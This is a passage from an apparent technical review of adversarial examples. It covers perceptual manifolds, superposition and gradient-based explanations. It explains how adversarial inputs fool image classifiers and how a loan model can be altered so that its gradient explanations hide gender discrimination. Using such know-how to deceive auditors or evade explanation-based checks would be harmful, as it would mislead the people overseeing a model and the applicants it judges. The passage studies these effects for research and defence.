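If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 100 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the ratio is only about 1.2. The ratio can therefore be low even when the samples vary along many directions, if a few of those directions have most of the variance.

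The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. On a surface of d dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds m is m^(−d). The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. The estimate of d is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d. For the networks it was still rising at a million samples, so their figures in the last column of this table are lower bounds.

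| Images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by CLIP as "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Natural, one class of scene photographs | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
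| Accepted by CLIP as one of those scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

An ordinary ImageNet network gave a participation ratio above 130,000, so the result doesn't depend on small images or on CLIP's training method.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to that of a text prompt. The perceptual manifold for the nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was as high-dimensional as those for real scenes, and its samples looked like the same kind of noise. An unregularised search can therefore meet the threshold for a concept that doesn't exist, so a high similarity score reached this way is no evidence that CLIP has learned a concept.

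The threshold of 0.6 is also very high. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague prompt that describes them, and white noise scores about 0.25. CLIP's measured perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore probably excludes nearly all ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

The starting images already vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions. With a million samples, pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3072 / (1 + 3072/1,000,000), or 3,063, and the reported value for the ordinary network is about 3,060. The search evidently moved the images so little that they kept the dimension of the noise. This means that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies close to almost any noise image, but the participation ratio is not a separate measurement of the region's shape.

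An earlier method that doesn't start from noise gives better evidence about the shape. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through training images of other classes and searched each slice for an image that the network assigns to the target class. A flat slice usually meets a flat surface only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, just as a line in a room usually hits a wall but misses another line. The whole space here has 3,072 dimensions, so if the search begins to succeed in slices of d* dimensions, the target class's region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d*. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every class's region had an effective dimension above 3,000.

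The comparison with human perception is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues use the dimension of natural photographs, 10 to 20, as the dimension of what people recognise. But people also recognise a cat through faint static, which can vary in every dimension. The set of images people would call cats therefore has far more than 20 dimensions, though it still excludes the network's noise samples.

### From dimension to distance

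Salvatore and colleagues worked out the link between dimension and distance for a simple shape. Suppose that a perceptual manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Along each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random values between 0 and 1, and the squared difference between them averages 1/6.

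With D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, for d = 20 and 12/6 = 2 for d = 3,060. The corresponding distances are 22.6 and 1.4. Two random images are also about 22.6 apart, so a random image is almost as far from a 20-dimensional ellipsoid as it is from another random image.

The second term depends on the region's size, so a high-dimensional region is close to everything only if it is also large. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, chosen to match an estimate of a real perceptual manifold's volume, R is about 19, which makes the second term zero for d = 20 and about 11 for d = 3,060. The simulated squared distance for a full-dimensional ellipsoid was about 50. The formula gives a lower value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its short axes. If all the radii were 1, the second term would be about 466 for d = 3,060, and the ellipsoid would be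 nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional one.

Even the simulated distance, about 7, is far larger than the change of 0.25 that fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. The ellipsoid explains why distance should fall as dimension rises, but not why adversarial changes are so small.

### Eighteen networks

If the hypothesis is right, robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the dimension fell steadily as accuracy under attack rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from nearly zero to about 600. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking of the networks.

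These two results are partly linked, because samples that barely move from the noise also keep its dimension. The fixed 90% threshold may exaggerate both. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the search has to go further in a robust network to reach 90%.

The evidence is also correlational. Nobody trained these networks specifically to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds, so adversarial training could be lowering the dimension and raising robustness separately. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and 15 types of image corruption, the opposite of the relationship for adversarial robustness. Larger training sets raised the dimension, and training on shuffled labels lowered it. A low dimension therefore doesn't indicate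 a better network in general.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on non-robust features can't explain their result, because robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold instead of just losing sensitivity to particular features. This objection seems weak, because a network that no longer responds to faint patterns needs larger changes to the image before it becomes confident. The search would therefore have to move further from the starting noise and erase more of it.

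### When people can recognise the samples

Samples from the ordinary network looked like noise for all ten classes. So did those from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, whose participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 60% accuracy under attack, the dog and horse samples were recognisable, with participation ratios of 307 and 289. In one with 71%, horses (140), dogs (133) and deer (80) were recognisable. Salvatore and colleagues judged recognisability by eye.

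*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reported a stronger effect. Unregularised searches on robust networks produced recognisable patterns for individual units, and each unit gave the same pattern from different starting images. The searches in the 2026 paper stopped at a probability threshold, which may have left more of the starting noise in place.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise images generated from noise. They optimised each image until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural photograph, and called the result a model metamer. For late layers of ten ordinary networks, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance, although the networks classified the images correctly.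 Matching a whole layer is a much stricter requirement than reaching 90% for one class, but it still allowed images that look like noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust networks, neither adversarially trained. One blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and its metamers were much more recognisable. This is consistent with *Feature Visualization*, which traces part of the noise to the layers that reduce resolution, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

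Much of the noise also seems specific to one network. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images that match the late layers of several networks at once can look natural, while images that match those of a single network remain unrecognisable.

### What regularisers change

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* ordered methods by how strongly they regularise the image, from no regularisation, which produces adversarial examples, to searching a dataset for images that activate the unit. It optimised its own images for 2,560 steps. Before each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. These changes suppress patterns that activate the unit only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid. The 2025 paper *Probing the Probes* still uses this approach.

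Other regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses real edges along with the noise. Feather and colleagues found that adding such a penalty made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, but still less recognisable than those of an adversarially trained network.

A third approach changes only how the search moves. It describes the image by its coarse and fine patterns instead of its pixels, and rescales them so that each step changes the coarse patterns more. Every image is still possible and still gets the same score, but the search reaches different ones first.

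*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) took this idea furthest. It represented an image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and optimised all the layers together to match a text prompt in CLIP, shifting the image and adding noise at every step. This produced recognisable pictures, such as one of a volcano erupting in Iceland. Optimising the pixels directly gave only noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and extra CLIP models without the layers gave images with some structure but little coherence.

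### Revealing a response or selecting part of it

The volcano is good evidence that a regulariser can reveal something in the network. A preference for coarse patterns contains no information about volcanoes, so the shape must have come from CLIP. In a smaller example from *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the visualisation of one unit was a muddy texture until stronger random transformations turned it into a cable-like structure. Dataset images that activated the unit also contained this structure.

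But the noise images match CLIP's prompts too. Fort and Whitaker write that the region of images sharing an embedding contains both interpretable pictures and noise-like ones, and that their method steers the search towards the interpretable ones. A regularised picture is therefore evidence that a unit responds to a pattern, but not that it responds only to patterns of that kind. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that, even among recognisable images, optimised pictures show only a few of the many that strongly activate a unit.

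With a trained image generator, selection is built into the method. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this explicit by drawing images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the probability density of x among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, β sets the strength of the preference for high activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0 the formula gives ordinary natural images, and as β grows it favours those that activate the unit more. An image with p(x) = 0 never appears, however strongly it activates the unit. The method shows how a unit's activity relates to natural images and excludes the rest of its response by design.

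People filter the pictures further when they choose which ones to publish. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) visualised a model of brain responses and found that the picture with the highest activation for a face-selective region was not the most face-like. It recommends choosing representative pictures by inspection. This makes the published pictures clearer, but their clarity is then weaker evidence about the model.

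A recognisable picture may not show how the network handles natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) visualised the output classes of an ImageNet network, with regularisation that made the pictures look more natural to people. They then compared the activations these pictures caused with those caused by natural images. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for natural images of a class resembled those for visualisations of the same class about as little as they resembled those for natural images of other classes. The similarity to the visualisations rose only in the last third.

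Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualisations can guarantee. Even if someone knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, many functions share these extremes and differ everywhere else. Without further knowledge of the unit, no method of predicting its response to other images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two activations. The researchers also altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while accuracy hardly changed. The theorem concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative about real networks, but that has to be checked against new images.

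In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to narrow this gap by matching the distribution of real images. Such methods may better describe a network's behaviour on natural images, though they leave out more of its behaviour on other inputs.

### Noise as a correct description

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently classifies some images near almost any random starting point as, for example, cats, while recognisable images fill a tiny part of the input space. Most of the images it classifies as cats are therefore unrecognisable, and a noise-like visualisation describes the network correctly. Researchers who want to know how it recognises cats in photographs still have good reason to regularise, provided they explain that the result shows only a selected part of what the network responds to.

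Networks use the directions that lead from noise into a perceptual manifold, but in ordinary networks these directions are not recognisable. It is harder to tell whether they are predictive, because natural images don't lie anywhere near the samples. Success with the gibberish prompt isn't evidence either way, because the prompt has no natural class to predict. For real classes, the best available evidence comes from Kumano and colleagues, who trained networks on noise with adversarial changes. The networks learned something about real digits but nothing about CIFAR-10 images. An image that looks like pure noise can therefore contain information about a class, at least for simple images.

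## Superposition: adversarial directions as interference between features

Samples from a perceptual manifold look like static, and so do most adversarial changes. According to the superposition theory, an adversarial change may look this way because it is the sum of tiny changes to a great many real features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers the layer passes on).

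### Storing more features than dimensions

A layer with d activations has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means that the network stores more features than that, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this. If the features have values x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, each of length 1, the layer's activations are

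h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

xᵢ + (the sum of xⱼ · (wᵢ·wⱼ) over all the other features j).

Everything after xᵢ is interference. For example, the toy networks stored five features in two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from the other two.

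This works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero for most inputs. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 then sets the false readings to zero. But if both neighbours of a feature are active, they add 0.62 to its reading, and the network responds to a feature that isn't there. Natural inputs rarely contain such combinations, but an attacker can create them.

### How much an attacker gains

Without superposition, the weights that connect the n feature values to one reading are (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, Elhage and colleagues write them as (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where the small entries come from the overlaps. An attacker who may change the feature values by a total Euclidean length e does best by following these weights, which moves the reading by e times their length. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/d, so the reading moves by about

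e · √(1 + (n − 1)/d).

With 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, the shift is 4.6e, compared with e if there were no overlap. The attacker changes the feature itself by 0.22e and a typical other feature by only 0.01e, but the 9,999 other features together contribute 4.4e of the shift. A better arrangement of directions would barely help, because the mean squared gain across all features can't be less than n/d, so the typical gain is at least 4.5.

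The linearity hypothesis relies on the same kind of sum, but superposition also explains why the small weights exist. Under superposition, the gain depends on the number of features per dimension, so widening a layer in proportion to its number of features doesn't make it easier to attack.

The calculation favors the attacker by assuming that every feature can be set separately, when changing an image's pixels can produce only some combinations of features. It also favors the attacker by ignoring the bias that the shift has to overcome. On the other hand, it covers only one layer, and false readings in one layer become inputs to the next.

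Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in their toy networks, using input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly because the ReLUs were at zero, and so had no gradient, 99% of the time. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how much of the problem superposition causes in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

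### Which way the cause runs

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, and varied how often the features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, which they measured by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions. A learned feature has a length of about 1, so dividing this sum by the number of dimensions gives roughly the number of learned features per dimension.

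Vulnerability rose with this measure, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. It dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition indirectly, by changing the data, which is a weakness of the experiment. They argue that the change in data should have hidden the effect, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through.

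They also tested whether making a network more robust changes its superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension in networks trained on equally sparse data, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap as the robust one. In toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

For real images, they could test only the second direction, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. With the same number of directions in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately.

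Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis for it. The error could also be lower because a robust network ignores much of an image's fine detail. Its activations would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, regardless of how much its features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points to untested confounds in this measure.

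### Sufficient, but not necessary

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so they can calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. The network passes the evidence through a narrow layer before scoring the classes.

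They proved that the best attack from class s to class t follows

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where E is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Inputs belonging to a third class change too if that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. The attacks they found matched this formula with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. That agreement is weak evidence for the theory, since the formula is simply the gradient of the margin and the attack follows gradients.

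Their controls are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. A wider layer might help just by adding capacity, so they also kept the width fixed and added classes. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also give an attacker more boundaries to aim for, but the two controls together make another explanation unlikely in this task.

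They then inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. An attack meant to turn a truck into a car, for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, they correlated the score changes for such bystander classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

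| Dimensions for the ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the layer narrows, as the theory predicts. But in a two-dimensional layer, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so pushing an image from "truck" to "car" has to move the other scores in a fairly fixed pattern, regardless of why the image was so easy to push.

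The last column is more of a problem for superposition as a general explanation. Cutting the overlap to a fifth left the classes hardly overlapping, yet it barely changed accuracy under attack. The weakness must then lie elsewhere, perhaps in interference between features in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because the wider layer did improve accuracy on blurred and noisy images. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may be secondary in networks with plenty of capacity.

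The pattern can also appear without a narrow layer. In transformers that lacked one, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the final representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Transfer through a shared arrangement

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which inputs in the artificial task tended to be active together. With independent inputs, each training run produced a different arrangement of the classes, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, nearly every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

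Image classifiers trained from scratch also arranged their classes similarly from run to run, placing cats closer to dogs, for example. But when the team started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement varied randomly between runs. Shared overlaps between classes couldn't explain transfer between networks like these, though shared overlaps in earlier layers still might.

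### Losing features or losing overlap

Adversarial training may reduce superposition even if superposition did not make the network vulnerable. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and that the remaining features overlap less because there are fewer of them.

Elimadi used the same toy set-up, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6.0 and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest sparsity levels, ordinary networks kept all 100 features.

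If this is right, the ResNet-18 result is weak evidence about what causes adversarial examples. The drop in superposition would be a side effect of losing fragile features, and it would occur even if overlap between features had never made the network vulnerable.

However, the experiment nearly guarantees its result. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore swamp any weak feature, whether or not it overlaps with others, and the network gains little by keeping it. "Non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, not that it predicts a class as the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues do, because these networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them.

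Both processes could operate at once, since dropping a faint feature also removes its overlap with the other features. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the features and changing only the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues did this in their artificial task by widening the layer, and the overlap mattered in that task.

### Measuring superposition in real networks

The toy measure needs the true list of features, which nobody has for a real network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. They work out each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute

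F = exp( −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) ).

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives a ratio, and any ratio above 1 counts as superposition. In toy networks, where the estimate could be checked, its correlation with the reference value was 0.94.

Adversarial training didn't lower F everywhere, as it should if superposition causes vulnerability. F as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

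Gorton and Lewis had reported less superposition in robust ResNet-18s. The two groups used different images, which may explain the disagreement. If it doesn't, reconstruction error and F can't both measure the overlap between features. Bereska and colleagues recommend their measure, F, only for comparisons, because it depends on the size of the dictionary and on how strongly training penalises activity. F also depends on how evenly activation is spread across features, which can change even when the features' directions don't.

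A sparse autoencoder's success does not prove that the model uses superposition. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features without it. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled experiments link adversarial examples to shared directions, but that it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

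### A rival to non-robust features, or an account of how they are stored?

Superposition and the feature theory mostly address different questions, although Gorton and Lewis's title sets them against each other. Ilyas and colleagues ask which patterns in the data a network relies on, while superposition concerns how the network stores them. A reading that mixes one predictive feature with thousands of unrelated ones even meets Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, as the score x + 10z did on the flat sheet.

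The theories predict different results for the experiment with wrong labels. Suppose a network's reading for "cat" responds slightly to wheels, only because the directions for cats and wheels overlap. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" then adds a trace of wheels to it. Wheels don't help to identify real cats, so a new network trained on such images would learn nothing useful from that trace. Interference alone therefore can't explain how networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images learned to classify natural ones.

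Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but this doesn't explain why the combination should point to the correct class in new images. The part of the attack that strengthens the cat feature itself could explain it, but with 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, that part makes up only 5% of the squared length of the change the attack makes.

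The overlaps would themselves be predictive if networks stored related features along similar directions, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks separated features that were often active together, so the interference came from features that rarely were. In the image classifiers, classes that look alike had similar directions, and a trace of "dog" probably helps predict whether an image shows a cat.

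A network can also mix features even when it has enough dimensions to keep them separate. According to *Feature Purification* (2020), ordinary training gives each hidden unit one main feature plus a small amount of many others, so attacks are dense mixtures of true features. Adversarial training removes most of these small amounts, so the remaining attacks use fewer features and look more like real images. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) adds that mixing lets an attack exploit features absent from the input as well as those present. If this is the main mechanism, widening a layer won't be enough to make a network robust.

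### Explaining an attack feature by feature

Both versions imply that a perturbation can look meaningless even though every part of it is a real feature. Wheels predict cars, and a person would recognise a full-sized change in them. Only their effect on the "cat" reading is an artefact. Thousands of such changes, each very small, look like static when added together. A list of the features that changed should be more informative than an image of the perturbation, and sparse autoencoders offer a way to produce that list.

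Gorton and Lewis counted the active dictionary features in ResNet-18. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images altered by a multi-step attack, but only to 128 for a one-step attack. The increase under the stronger attack fits the superposition theory, but an unusual input might activate more features for other reasons, and Gorton and Lewis report no comparison with random noise.

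Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary test on CLIP's image network, using an autoencoder with a dictionary of 49,152 features for 768 dimensions. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether the attack still worked. At three of the four layers tested, accuracy on attacked images rose only from 0% to 1% or 2%. At the last layer it rose to 11%, but there the reconstruction also cut accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%. The dictionary therefore captures most of what makes the attack work, but this doesn't show that its features are meaningful, because a dictionary this large can approximate almost any change in the activations.

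*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses dictionary features to detect attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The method finds the features that respond more to attacked images than to clean ones, then flags any new image that activates too many of them. When it combined three layers, precision and recall stayed above 90% in most tests on kinds of images that weren't used to choose the features. It needed at least 128 features for stable recall, which suggests that the attacks spread over many features. The autoencoder's reconstruction error barely differed between clean and attacked images, so attacks on this model seem to change the combination of features more than they add something the dictionary lacks.

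Similarly, in text, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adversarial phrases made for different language models activate overlapping sets of features. The overlap was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.09 for random comparisons.

Explaining an attack is harder than detecting it. It requires multiplying each feature's change by its effect on the margin, checking that the total accounts for the wrong answer, and then showing that those features mean the same thing in attacked images as in natural ones. None of these experiments goes that far. The last step may be difficult, because *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small changes to an input can also alter what a sparse autoencoder appears to find in it.

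## Gradient explanations: keeping or discarding the part that leaves the data manifold

Most gradient explanations display the gradient over the input itself rather than listing features, so their designers must decide whether to keep the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. Removing it gives a cleaner picture of what the network has learned if that part is an artefact, but hides something the network relies on if it contains faint predictive patterns.

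### A loan model whose gradient is mostly off the manifold

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the score is (0.9, 0.1), which shows that the model judges applicants mainly by gender.

The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every real applicant now lies on the plane 0.4 × income − tax = 0 in the three-dimensional input space. The bank can add any multiple of 0.4 × income − tax to the score without changing the result for any real applicant. Adding 1,000 times this expression changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender now looks almost irrelevant in the gradient, but the model discriminates exactly as before.

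The gradient's component along (0, 0.4, −1) is the off-manifold part, and the rest lies in the plane.

| | Gender | Income | Tax | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 1,077 |
| On-manifold part | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.90 |
| Off-manifold part | 0 | 400.01 | −1000.03 | 1,077 |

The manipulation does not change the on-manifold part of the explanation, so discarding the much larger off-manifold part makes the discrimination visible again.

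But the discarded part also affects the score. If a clerk enters a tax figure that is too low by 0.0018, the score rises by 1.8, which equals the difference in score between a woman and a man with the same income. The on-manifold part of the gradient does not show this sensitivity.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Anders and colleagues proved that the manipulation also works for curved manifolds. For any classifier, there is another with the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold and whatever off-manifold gradient the manipulator wants. If the manifold has d dimensions in a space of D, the manipulator can bring the gradient map within a mean squared error of d/D of any chosen picture, on a scale where the worst possible mismatch is 1. For CIFAR-10, with d = 150 and D = 3,072, the error would be under 0.05.

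They tried this on networks for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a copy of each network to keep the original's outputs while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the similarity between the copies' explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. After they projected both networks' explanations onto an estimate of the data manifold, the explanations looked alike again and were less noisy. Estimating the manifold for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

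This is a good argument against using raw gradients as proof that a model is fair. It is weaker evidence that the off-manifold part of an ordinary network's gradient is meaningless, because here someone changed that part on purpose. The modified network also responds differently to altered images, and its strange gradient correctly describes that response.

In the earlier paper *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the image instead of the network. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its explanation matched that of a cat photograph, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the network's classification never changed.

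They blame curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so where that surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Their bound on the turn is

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface.

Their remedy, rounding off the corners of the network's ReLU units when computing the explanation, largely recovered the original maps. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold might not help against this manipulation, because the on-manifold part can also change direction.

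### Measuring how much of an explanation lies on the manifold

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) go further than Anders and colleagues and argue that an explanation must lie along the data manifold to be meaningful. They score an explanation by dividing the length of its on-manifold part by its total length. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space, so only a higher score indicates a connection with the data.

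They needed images from a known manifold. For digits, they trained a generative model on MNIST and used the images it produced, which lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. A random direction scores about 0.1 there. For CIFAR-10, they replaced each photograph with an autoencoder's reconstruction and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. This avoids a problem with Shamir and colleagues' experiments, where the networks were trained on photographs containing detail that the autoencoder lost. But this method can't show whether a network trained on the original photographs would use that detail.

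The raw gradient scored above the random level on all six datasets, which also included letters, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Three popular refinements scored higher still on every dataset:

- Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

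On the digits, the raw gradient averaged 0.31 and Input × Gradient 0.40. The on-manifold part often made sense to a viewer. For a 3, for instance, it was negative where extra strokes would complete an 8. The off-manifold part consisted of scattered spots.

Bordt and colleagues also ran a user study. In 600 comparisons on digits, people chose the on-manifold part as the more structured one 580 times and never chose the off-manifold part. When they compared two explanations of the same digit, they chose the one with the larger on-manifold fraction 315 times and the other 143 times. On CIFAR-10, people said Input × Gradient highlighted the object better than the raw gradient, by 217 to 36. This result is hard to interpret because Input × Gradient contains a copy of the image, so it tends to look like the object whatever the network does.

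The study is good evidence that people recognise on-manifold directions, but not that these directions account for the network's decisions, because participants weren't asked what the network had used and couldn't have known. Bordt and colleagues themselves point out that a random on-manifold direction also looks structured, and they treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

A pixel-deletion benchmark has a similar limitation. It removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls. On the digits, a ranking based only on the manifold, not the network, did better than every explanation method, so a method can evidently do well on this benchmark by describing the data.

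Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's gradient aligns with the data manifold either, so the gradient can be misleading even if nobody has tampered with the network. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the best-separating network makes no errors, yet its gradient lies along the manifold for about half of the inputs and at right angles to it for the other half.

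### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

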